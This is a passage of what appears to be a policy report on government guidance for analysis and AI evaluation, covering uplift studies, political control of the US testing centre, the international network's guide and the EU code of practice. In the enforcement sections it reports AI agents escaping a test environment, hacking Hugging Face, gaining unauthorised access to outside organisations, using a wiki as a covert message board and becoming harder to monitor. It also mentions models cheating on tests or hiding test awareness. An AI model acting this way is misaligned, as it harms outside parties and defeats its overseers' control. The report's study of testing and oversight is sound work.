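A typical uplift study has the same design as the UK government's briefing-notes example. Researchers randomly choose which participants get the model, and a judge who doesn't know who had it assesses the results. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. To study a dangerous skill, researchers would use a harmless task that needs similar techniques.

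Sample size is a bigger problem for uplift studies than for benchmarks, because each extra data point is a person who may need days in a laboratory. If 20% of novices succeed without the model and 35% succeed with it, researchers would need about 135 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 25 in each group, the chance falls to about 23%, and the 95% margin of error on the difference is 24 percentage points either way. Finding no significant uplift in the smaller study would therefore be very weak evidence that the model doesn't help novices.

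Studies need even more people when success is rare. To detect an increase in the success rate from 1% to 4%, which could be a very serious change for a biological weapon, researchers would need about 420 people in each group. They can use smaller groups if they test single steps of the process, where more people succeed, but then they have to assume that help with the steps adds up to help with the whole process.

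The result also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. The study measures the effect of having the AI model at all if the group has only a search engine, and what the new model adds if the group has last year's model. The second comparison can hide a gradual increase across releases, though it may seem more relevant to a decision about releasing the new model. For example, if five releases each add 3 points, the success rate rises by 15 points, but each study would find only a small change.

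People don't always stay in their assigned groups either. If a fifth of the comparison group secretly used the same AI model, their success rate in the first example would rise from 20% to 23%, and the measured uplift would fall from 15 points to 12, making the model look safer than it is. Researchers therefore have to monitor which tools people use, and should decide in advance how to treat those who break the rules.

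A study of 270 people takes months to organise, and companies may release several new models in that time. The result may soon be out of date, but advice on choosing the comparison group should last longer.

### Political control of the testing centre

The centre behind these documents has had three names in about three years. It was the US AI Safety Institute when it asked for comments on a draft about the misuse of AI models, listed in U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024). By January 2026 it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and that autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's main web page on AI dates from 2017 and was last modified on 30 September 2026. It now has the heading "Super intelligence", and this report cites it as NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017).

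A new word can confuse readers, even though it doesn't change how anyone should run a test. Outside the US government, "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people. A reader who sees "SI-driven uplift" in a title could reasonably think the draft concerns future systems, when it is relevant to models already in use.

The loss of published results matters more. Hsiao reported in June 2026 that, according to unnamed people, the administration had ordered the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August, members of Congress began to ask why the centre's reports on the safety of AI systems had suddenly ceased. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), confirmed that the centre had stopped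 publishing its research.

The centre published its draft on uplift studies two weeks after that story, so the halt evidently did not cover advice on methods. As a result, outsiders can read the centre's advice on how to test a model and report the results, but cannot check whether its own tests meet that standard.

According to ABC News, two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent head. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

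Critics fear the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It said that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would keep the United States in the lead.

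There is a reasonable security argument for withholding some results, because a detailed report on which model is best at hacking would help hackers choose one. But that doesn't justify withholding everything the centre used to publish, since the centre could remove the dangerous details and still release its methods and overall conclusions.

A second dispute concerns the White House's own voluntary framework for testing whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Trump ordered the framework on 2 June, and an official said the government had finished it on time, Stanciuc (2026) reported in August in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The government released so little about how the tests work that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued several agencies for documents. Hale (2026) reported the group's concern that secrecy could conceal corruption in *Federal agencies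 sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

The two sides reached an agreement in September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later refused to hand over key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Keeping the test questions secret would be easy to defend, since a company that knew them could train its model to do well or badly, but it is harder to justify hiding from the public which abilities the government tests, what counts as a worrying result and what happens after one.

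These events establish that the centre has little protection from political control. An administration that can stop its public reports and oversee its staff could probably also change its guidance, much as Trump reversed the revision of Circular A-4. The events do not establish capture, because nobody has identified a company that asked for the reports to be halted. OpenAI, which might have gained from less scrutiny, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

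### Signs of adoption

Other governments have made the clearest use of the January draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its own guide on it. There is little public evidence that the draft has changed how AI companies or independent testers work.

Evaluators may use the methods NIST recommends without having been influenced by its draft. METR runs each task several times, gives confidence intervals and qualifies its claims, all of which NIST recommends, but it introduced its time-horizon measure ten months before the draft appeared. NIST also drew on the existing practices of leading AI organisations, so where a company's methods match the draft, NIST may have taken them from the company.

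The companies' own reports would provide better evidence. Researchers could compare the test results that companies published with new models in the year before the draft and the year after, counting how many gave a margin of error, explained what each benchmark was meant to measure and included results for individual questions. An increase could still have other causes, as with the British plans for policy evaluation. NIST has shown interest in the general problem by publishing a report on assessing the impact of AI standards (NIST 2026) in the same month as the draft.

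## The international network's guide and the EU code of practice

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a voluntary guide that builds on NIST's January draft. The European Union, one of the Network's ten members, had published a code of practice with similar requirements a year earlier. Signing the code is also voluntary, but companies use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act. The guide gives testers more practical instruction than the code does. The code covers more of what a safety decision depends on, but it leaves companies a lot of freedom to decide how good a test has to be.

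### The Network and its readers

Governments set up the Network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the name and made the UK the Network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. They finished the guide in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026.

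UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) is for outside evaluators who test models for governments and businesses, using tests built by others. It says these evaluators play a crucial role in "promoting trusted adoption of AI". The typical reader is therefore closer to a consultant helping a bank choose a chatbot than to a company deciding whether its new model is too dangerous to release.

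The Network took its principles for designing a test from NIST's draft and repeatedly refers readers to it for details, so its advice partly depends on an unfinished document. NIST also has national aims. Its *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the agency's testing centre will keep using the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests". That is a reason to watch future editions, though nothing in the current advice obviously favours American companies.

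### From an objective to a score

Like NIST's draft, the guide recommends that evaluators first define what they want to measure and then choose suitable benchmarks. It also recommends reading some of the questions and avoiding any benchmark on which the leading models all score too close to the top to tell them apart.

During elicitation, evaluators should record every change to the prompts and settings, with the reason for it. They should also record whether the model's safeguards were on and which provider's servers ran it, because the same model can perform differently on different servers.

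The Network suggests using a small exploratory set of about two to five questions to catch a model that is running badly, by checking that results roughly match the developer's published scores. A set this small would expose a completely broken model, but it could easily miss one that was somewhat worse than it should be. With five questions, a model that should score 80% would get at least two wrong 26% of the time, while a faulty version that scores only 60% would get at least four right 34% of the time.

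When a question has no single correct answer, another language model often scores the answers. The Network advises evaluators to compare this AI judge's scores with human scores on a representative sample. If the judge rejected 5% of good answers and accepted 10% of bad ones, a model that answered 40% of questions well would score 44%, and one that answered 20% well would score 27%. Both scores would be too high, and the gap between them would shrink from 20 points to 17. Adding questions would not correct this error.

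Evaluators should keep full logs of what the model and the judge did, and record the versions of the model and the test code. They can search the logs for cheating, such as a model finding a solution file in the test environment. Language models can scan the logs when there are too many for people to read, but evaluators should check a sample of the findings. The Network recommends isolating the test from other systems and turning off internet access unless the test needs it.

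The advice on evaluation awareness is less detailed because the science is less developed. If a model's output mentions that it may be taking a test, evaluators should report this and discuss how it could affect the result. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and how to measure this is still an open research problem.

The Network also considers it best practice to plan, review and approve experiments before starting work on the model, but it mentions this only in the glossary. Someone who follows the steps in order could therefore miss one of the best protections against choosing a convenient method after seeing the results.

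### Splitting a benchmark

The Network's suggested split between tuning and testing could mislead evaluators who have few questions. As a starting point, it recommends tuning on 70 to 80% of the questions and keeping 20 to 30% for the final score. On a benchmark of 200 questions, that leaves 40 to 60. If the final set has 50 questions and the model gets half of them right, the 95% margin of error is

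1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percentage points either way.

| Questions for tuning | Questions for the final score | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 40 | 15 points |
| 150 | 50 | 14 points |
| 140 | 60 | 13 points |
| 50 | 150 | 8 points |

Suppose a company adds safeguards to any model that scores at least 50%. A score of 40% on 50 questions would have an interval from about 26% to 54%, so the company couldn't be confident that the model's true score was below 50%.

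In a footnote, the Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is typically what matters. An evaluator with a very large benchmark would not need to use most of it for tuning. With 2,000 questions, for example, they could tune on 200 and keep 1,800 for testing, which would reduce the margin to 2.3 points.

That caveat is correct, but it doesn't much help someone who has only 200 questions. METR does the opposite of the rule of thumb, tuning on a small set and testing on a larger one. This is probably better for a small safety test, because the final score will be much more precise, even though the evaluator may settle on a slightly worse prompt. The exception is when a model's performance depends heavily on the prompt, because too little tuning could then hide a dangerous ability.

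### What the guide leaves out

The Network excluded most of the tests a company would need before releasing a potentially dangerous model. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) lists the exclusions. For a model that might help with cyberattacks, these exclusions would leave the following questions unanswered.

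| Left out of the guide | Question that remains |
|---|---|
| Agent tasks | Can the model carry out a whole attack, using tools over many steps? |
| Red-teaming | Can users get around its safeguards? |
| Propensity tests | Would it break into a system when nobody had asked it to? |
| Uplift studies | Does it make an unskilled attacker more likely to succeed? |
| Expert assessment | Can it do specialist work as well as a professional? |
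| Open-world evaluations | How does it perform on long, messy tasks in real conditions? |
| Building new tests | What should an evaluator do if no existing test covers the danger? |
| Interpreting results | How high a score is too high? |

An evaluator who follows the guide gets a sound measurement of how well a model answers existing questions. That could be enough to rule out a danger if the model failed at basic steps that any attacker would have to get right, but a high score leaves all eight questions unanswered. Leading models now do well on many existing benchmarks, so scores low enough to rule out a danger are becoming rarer.

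The Network refers readers to other organisations' advice on some of these subjects, including METR's on agents and RAND's on uplift studies. It plans to work on agents next but has not set a date for revising the guide.

Members have dealt with some of the gaps in separate papers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) is about complete products. A model that invents a historical fact may invent a refund policy when it is part of a customer service chatbot. To set a pass mark, the institute suggests that evaluators either identify failures that are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise, or compare the system with a person, a similar product or its own previous version.

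The French paper, as UK AISI summarises it, advises evaluators with limited resources to first ask which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. They can then run a light test and look more closely only if they find something. This is good advice for safety testing, where a company could otherwise run dozens of benchmarks without having decided what would make it delay a release.

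In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer and to include a confidence interval with almost every score. It also asks them to withhold dangerous material, methods for defeating safeguards, and enough of the test questions to stop developers from training on them. Withholding test questions is hard to reconcile with the guide's advice to begin with public benchmarks.

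### What the EU code requires

The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models could cause large-scale harm, or "systemic risk", such as through biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI that escapes human control. These companies have to assess and reduce the risks, and the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how. Companies that don't sign the code can show by other means that they comply with the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation.

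Appendix 3 of the chapter requires model evaluations to have external validity, internal validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means a result reflects what the model did in the test, rather than a fault such as a scoring error. Reproducibility means repeating the test in the same way gives a consistent result.

This list omits construct validity, which the Network stresses in its guide. A test could be free of errors and give the same result every time, yet measure the wrong ability. Other parts of the code partly fill this gap. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, companies should design their tests using models of how each risk could lead to harm, and they commit to estimating the likelihood and severity of each risk. The EU had therefore settled, for the companies it regulates, a question that the Network's members still left open in February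 2026.

The appendix also demands more on elicitation than the guide does. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the requirement as using at least state-of-the-art methods to avoid underestimating the model or being deceived by it. The effort must match what people who might misuse the model could do. If criminals could retrain a model on hacking data, a company that tried only a few simple prompts would probably fall short.

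Companies must also have independent outsiders test their models, with two exemptions. One applies when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The other is for models that are "similarly safe" to one that has already been shown to comply, which companies judge partly by comparing benchmark results. A benchmark with too few questions makes this second exemption easier to claim, because it will usually show no significant difference even if the new model is somewhat more dangerous. A company claiming the exemption should have to show that its comparison could rule out an important increase in danger.

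Commitment 8 of the code resembles the Aqua Book's division of roles. Companies must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The wording was unclear enough that in October 2026 the European Commission published a legal analysis, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), with a detailed checklist. A checklist can help an inspector find out whether a company has an assurer, but the inspector would still have to judge whether that person could overrule someone who wanted to release a model.

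### Signatories and legal powers

Most of the companies concerned have signed the EU code of practice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Extracts from the Commission's website collected by AI for Less Suffering list Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories and show that xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025 but is still subject to the AI Act.

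The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes the powers that its AI Office has had since 2 August 2026:

- It can demand documents and other information.
- It can demand access to a model and test it, or have somebody else do so.
- It can order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU.
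- It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can also fine companies for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, which gives the EU a way to check claims. The Network has no equivalent because it cannot require anyone to answer its questions.

The European Commission calls informal discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough. The AI Office also chairs a task force in which signatories discuss how to apply the code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that signatories discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in July 2026. These clauses typically let a company loosen its safeguards if rivals have already released equally dangerous models. Companies know practical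 details that regulators need, but they also have an interest in a generous reading of such clauses.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that companies whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

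Two incidents that summer made the questions about testing more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the AI Office requested information from both companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the AI Act covered the incidents.

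The OpenAI case also shows why the Network's exclusion of agent tasks matters. Its guide advises evaluators to isolate tests as a way to prevent cheating, but when an agent can attack other computers, isolation also has to protect everyone outside the test.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies as of 6 December and could open formal investigations that month. It had not fined either company over the incidents.

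The Commission does not appear to have amended the safety chapter either. It has clarified the text through its October analysis and discussions with signatories, which is quicker than amending it but does not fill gaps in the original, such as the missing reference to construct validity.

### Signs of changed practice

The code has affected some companies' paperwork. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met that requirement.

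METR (2025) has published a sample safety framework for companies, with notes that link its text to the code and the AI Act. The framework covers validity, reproducibility, elicitation, safety margins and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. A company that adopted it would be making promises in line with the code, but the template is not evidence that anyone has tested a model better.

The Future of Life Institute came closer to examining practice in November 2025, when it compared eight developers' reports with the elicitation requirement. The reports covered models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek's R1. At least one developer let its model use a flexible amount of computing effort in cyber tests and reported results from five attempts at some tasks involving weapons of mass destruction. Both practices are useful, but some companies used similar ones before the code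 existed. Without a similar comparison of earlier reports, the findings can't show that the code led developers to adopt them.

Companies have also been giving information to the AI Office privately since 2025, in talks meant to improve how they assess and reduce risk. The European Commission describes the purpose of these talks but not their results. Even a short public summary of what companies changed, with examples, would help outsiders judge whether the talks worked.

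### Premature, burdensome and vague

When the code was a draft, industry critics argued that it was too early to require outside testing, because the science of evaluation was young and there were few qualified evaluators. They wanted the code to encourage it instead. The exemption for companies that can't find an evaluator partly addresses this objection, though it also gives them less reason to help more evaluators gain experience. The incidents of 2026 strengthen the case against waiting, but they don't improve the available tests, so companies should meet the requirement without treating a favourable result as proof of safety.

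The complaint about burden is weaker because the safety chapter applies only to the few companies that make the most advanced models, though the work would still be harder for Mistral than for Google. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes a paper that the AI Office helped to write on how to get useful information from tests without excessive effort. The French idea of starting with light tests would also reduce the work, if those tests were good enough to show when a model needed a closer look.

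Vagueness is the most serious problem. In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out numerical performance indicators and told readers not to expect any in the final code. It strengthened the reporting requirements instead. An inspector can check whether a company reported its elicitation methods, but "state-of-the-art" is not a fixed standard for judging them.

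*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that companies still partly define safety for themselves, including by deciding what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. It proposes a public classification of these decisions, which would make companies' choices visible without dictating them. This would help reveal when a company stopped testing as soon as it got a convenient result.

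There are good reasons to avoid fixed scores: one set in 2025 would probably be out of date by now, and companies could train their models to stay within it. ISED gives a similar warning about rigid reporting templates. But the code could still be more precise about the quality of the evidence, for example by requiring companies to state the smallest increase in a dangerous skill that each test was likely to detect. An inspector could check that calculation even after the benchmark had changed.

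Flexible rules also need inspectors who can check companies' claims independently. An open letter described by Uuk points out that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. The European Commission says the AI Office has more than 125 staff, but they include lawyers, economists and administrators, and AI safety is only one of its six units. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

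The EU has started to do more testing itself. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the AI Office ran cybersecurity tests on AI agents for the Network in 2025. In July 2026 the Commission announced plans for an EU capacity to evaluate advanced models, according to MLex's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity, AI sets out model evaluations* (2026). By September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If these testers publish their methods and report how far their results differ from the companies', outsiders will have their first good evidence of how reliable the declarations are.

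## What made guidance work, and how it was captured or went out of date

Of the eight cases, only the Magenta Book has repeated counts showing clear improvement in practice, and part of the increase in those counts is due to a looser definition of a good plan.

| Guidance | Owner | Source of force | Who checks | Time between revisions | Measured effect on practice | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
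| Green Book | HM Treasury | Approval of spending | Treasury | 2 to 4 years since 2018 | None measured; same faults in 2020 and 2025 | Funders' unofficial benefit-cost thresholds |
| Magenta Book | HM Treasury and Evaluation Task Force | Approval of spending | Evaluation Task Force | 6 years | Major projects with a robust plan: 8% in 2019, 34% in 2025 | Two-thirds of major projects still had no robust plan |
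| Aqua Book | Cross-government working group | Professional standard | Colleagues; auditors occasionally | 10 years | None measured; serious lapses in 2022 | Nobody with the job of updating it or checking its use |
| UK statistics code | Office for Statistics Regulation | Statute and a public badge | Office for Statistics Regulation | About 7 years between main editions | None measured | Figures kept the badge while survey response collapsed |
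| Circular A-4 | OMB | White House review of draft rules | OIRA, part of OMB | 20 years, then a reversal within 15 months | No lasting rise in scores, 2008–13 | Return to an outdated discount rate |
| OECD Test Guidelines | OECD member countries | Duty to accept conforming studies | Laboratory inspectors and regulators | Some change every year; a new one can take over 10 years | Estimated saving of €309.5 million a year | Regulators set aside studies from outside the system |
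| NIST drafts | NIST's AI testing centre | None; voluntary | Nobody | No final version of the benchmark draft | None measured | Political control of what the centre publishes |
| Network guide and EU code | The Network; European Commission | Guide voluntary; code tied to the AI Act | Nobody for the guide; AI Office for the code | No revision yet | None measured | Guide omits most safety tests; code sets no clear standard of quality |

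### Features that went with better practice

The clearest improvement was in plans for policy evaluation. More major projects had robust plans after the Treasury tightened its rules for approving spending and senior officials wrote to project leaders. Large projects under the Green Book also need Treasury approval, but the Treasury found the same weaknesses in strategic cases in 2020 and 2025. OIRA can send back draft US regulations, but the analyses supporting them showed no lasting improvement.

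This kind of gate gives officials a reason to supply what the gatekeeper asks for, but little reason to do more. For example, the National Audit Office found that the Treasury's spending teams asked departments for more analysis of uncertainty only case by case. It recommended that the Treasury routinely require a range instead of a single estimate.

Departments must publish a major project's business case within four months after the Treasury approves it. By then the Treasury can no longer withhold approval, which is its best means of making them publish. This may help explain why some departments had published nothing a year later.

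The gatekeeper also has to want good analysis. The restored 2003 version of Circular A-4 calls for estimates of both benefits and costs, but *Regulatory Blind Spots* (Farber, 2026) argues that Trump's agencies overlook important benefits of the regulations they are repealing. If this is right, White House review is not stopping agencies from falling short of the White House's own guidance.

Outside checkers achieved most when they could examine the raw material and publish what they found. The National Audit Office found large errors in models that only the modelling teams had reviewed. It also reported that just nine of 17 departments had published lists of their business-critical models since 2013, and that only four of those lists had changed since January 2017. The UK government's *Addendum to the Aqua Book* (2023) advised departments to publish a list at least once a year. The audit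 probably prompted that advice, but checking whether departments follow it would require another audit.

The statistics regulator could publish its findings and take away the badge, but it set the Office for National Statistics (ONS) no specific deadlines until survey response had been falling for about ten years. GAO, the American audit office, checked only whether key elements of an analysis were present, so weak analyses could pass. A published outside check therefore helps only if the checker acts early and judges the quality of the analysis.

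Training is harder to judge. Many English councils don't have the staff to write a good business case, so some training must be necessary. But ONS was full of trained statisticians, and its main employment survey failed because managers cut the money for interviewers. Cordes, the economist who reviewed the 2023 draft of Circular A-4, feared that agencies would apply its new methods inconsistently unless they and OIRA invested in more analytical skill.

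The British government is now trying to spread skills to the regions. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) describes a pilot in eight places that lets civil servants and council staff work in each other's organisations, and a state investment fund that has placed advisers in four city regions. The Treasury has not yet reported whether either scheme has improved a business case.

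The evidence for short texts is weaker still. Officials told the Treasury that the shorter Green Book was easier to use, but that doesn't show they used it well. A shorter manual takes less time to read, but the analysis is just as much work. Agencies skipped the harder parts of the 2003 version of Circular A-4, even though it is about half the length of the 2023 version, which the GW Regulatory Studies Center put at more than 90 pages.

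### The document and the institution around it

Few of the studies can separate a document's effect from the effect of the institution around it. The best available evidence comes from periods when one changed while the other stayed mostly the same.

Three cases suggest that the institutions around government guidance matter more than its text. Between 2023 and 2025, the main text of the Magenta Book stayed the same, but pressure from the centre of government increased and more major projects had robust plans. The Treasury rewrote the Green Book in 2020 but kept the same approval process, and officials' habits did not change. The government published the Aqua Book in 2015 without giving anyone the job of checking whether departments used it, and auditors reported serious lapses in 2022.

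This evidence is only suggestive, because other things changed too and nobody measured what would have happened without the documents. A proper test would score analyses in the same way before and after a new edition, and compare them with similar work by people who did not have it. None of the eight cases includes such a test. The Treasury could have run one with place-based business cases, but it did not choose the four areas trying them at random.

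Officials at the centre of government seem to have drawn the same conclusion about pressure. The UK government's *Progress on major project action plan* (2026) reports that Cat Little, the chief operating officer of the civil service, wrote to the leaders of all major projects in August 2025 to remind them of their duty to evaluate. Yet HM Treasury hopes its changes to the Green Book will last "without the need for active policing", although nothing in the record of the older manuals supports that hope.

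### A test for capture

People often infer capture from who gained. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. They define capture as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should:

- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
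- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry acted to bring about the change, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss's favourite example of weak evidence is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, to a railway president. Olney advised him not to seek the abolition of the federal commission that regulated railways, because it would come to share the industry's view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter is evidence only of what one interested observer expected.

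The public interest is the hardest part to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests defining it by the purpose of the laws Congress has passed. That would work for the British statistics code, which rests on an Act of Parliament, but not for the Green Book, which has no statute of its own. Guidance on method can usually be judged by a narrower test, whether the text matched the evidence available at the time. That test cannot settle choices about values, such as how much weight to give to poorer people.

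By the same test, President Trump's restoration of the old Circular A-4 was a political choice rather than capture. Carpenter and Moss use "corrosive capture" for cases in which an industry gets rules weakened, and they think deregulation is less likely to qualify if voters have sanctioned it through elections. Trump had campaigned on cutting regulation, and he restored the circular openly, in an order published in the Federal Register (2025). No company is known to have asked for it.

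It still left agencies with an outdated discount rate, and OMB's next step made the guidance less consistent. In April 2025 OMB's director restored the 1992 text of a companion circular on the costs and benefits of federal programmes, but kept a January 2025 appendix with new figures for decisions such as whether to lease or buy (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). Agencies therefore had guidelines more than thirty years old for deciding whether a programme was worth its cost.

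Capture comes in degrees. In what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, an industry makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. In strong capture, the public would be better off if the policy were scrapped or completely replaced. The remedy for a weakly captured manual is therefore to correct it, not to let everyone choose their own method.

### Routes of capture

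The closest case of capture by rewriting the text is the American judges' manual, which lost its climate chapter eight days after Republican attorneys general objected. Like Trump, the attorneys general were elected, but unlike him they had no authority over the document. Evidence that fossil fuel companies organised the objection is missing, so the case for capture by the attorneys general is stronger than for capture by the industry.

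The changes to the Green Book are less suspicious, although mayors who wanted more money for their regions pressed for them. London had the most to lose, but *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*, from the city's public data service, London Datastore, describes the reforms as a change of emphasis, not a rejection of cost-benefit analysis.

**Choosing who drafts.** An interested party can influence guidance by helping to choose who drafts it. An article in ProMarket lists selecting biased experts as a way to capture regulation, along with offering well-paid jobs to cooperative officials. None of the eight cases shows a party filling a drafting group with its supporters. The Treasury's panel of advisers in 2025 included three regional authorities, all from the north of England, but ministers assigned the discount rate to two academics who published their reasoning.

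Outsiders can look for this kind of capture only if they know who wrote the document. The Government Analysis Function names the 14 officials who produced the 2025 Aqua Book. Myers and colleagues complained that the FDA did not say who had prepared its 2008 draft assessment of BPA, which it released before its own scientific advisers had finished their report.

Drafters can also absorb an industry's assumptions even if nobody chose them for that reason. NIST relied partly on leading AI companies for its draft on benchmarks, and may have adopted their view of what makes a test reasonable. Carpenter and Moss call this cultural capture but require the same evidence for it, including proof that companies deliberately tried to shape the regulator's thinking. Nobody has produced that evidence about NIST.

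**Controlling publication.** The Trump administration stopped NIST's testing centre from publishing its research, and OpenAI's lawyers had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol. This kind of capture is especially hard to prove. Critics can compare a rewritten manual with the original, but they can't read a withheld report and may not even know it exists.

**Fixing which evidence counts.** Four panels assessed BPA within a short period and had access to essentially the same research. *Biomonitoring Studies Should Be Used by Regulatory Agencies to Assess Human Exposure* attributes their different conclusions to the different studies they selected. Myers and colleagues report that a National Toxicology Program panel rejected two of the industry's GLP studies as unusable, while the FDA and EFSA continued to rely on studies of that kind.

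The filter suited manufacturers, but trade associations denied wanting it. Becker, Janus and colleagues wrote in *Good Laboratory Practices* (2010) that they had never argued for excluding academic studies in advance, and they agreed that researchers should disclose their funding. The best evidence of action by industry is the scoring system that three BASF scientists proposed in 1997. To establish capture, a critic would have to show that the scientists meant the system to shut out inconvenient research and that regulators adopted the filter because of that system. Even then, the capture would probably be weak, because GLP still makes it harder to invent results.

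### Routes of fossilisation

Outdated guidance does not prove that someone blocked an update. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large American textile companies stopped asking for changes to the limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply, and presumed that they valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also survive because of inertia, political institutions that make change difficult, or public support. The same caution applies to guidance, and most of the delays in the eight cases have more ordinary explanations than capture.

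**Numbers that nobody has to update.** The Green Book's growth figure and OMB's main discount rates stayed in place for about twenty years. OMB had a routine for updating its leasing rates but not its main discount rates. Uncertainty also makes it easier to leave old figures unchanged. HM Treasury accepts in its guidance on discounting that the evidence supports "a range of plausible values" for growth, so 2% did not become obviously wrong at any one point.

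**Slow validation.** The OECD's guide to validating chemical tests took from 1998 to 2005 to write, and its revision began only in 2023. *Avoiding a reproducibility crisis in regulatory toxicology* (Jacobs, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) gives dates for several tests. For one skin allergy test, the trial across several laboratories took less than a year and ended in early 2010, but the OECD did not adopt the test until 2015. For a test on fish gill cells, the laboratory work was over by 2016, and the OECD adopted it in 2021. In both cases, most of the time passed after the experiments. Another skin allergy test went through the whole process in three years, so long delays are not inevitable.

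Some people have suggested making trials across several laboratories optional. Jacobs and colleagues object. One test for hormone-like chemicals gave encouraging results in the laboratory that developed it, then failed when others tried it. In another test, laboratories agreed only 54% of the time on chemicals that block oestrogen. These failures support the group's objection, even though five of its seven members worked for companies such as BASF and Dow, which may prefer familiar tests.

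Regulators can avoid some of the delay by accepting evidence from a test before it becomes an official guideline. *Critical appraisal of the European Commission roadmap towards phasing out animal testing* explains that European chemicals law already allows this. The regulator then has to judge each study for itself.

**People may keep using the edition they learned after a new one is published.** HM Treasury has withdrawn earlier versions of the Green Book, but four months after the 2026 edition appeared it still had to update the syllabus of its main training course, so officials could earn a qualification in 2026 from a course designed around the old edition. A late start date can have a similar effect. OMB's 2023 circular had applied to most final rules for only about a month when Trump revoked it.

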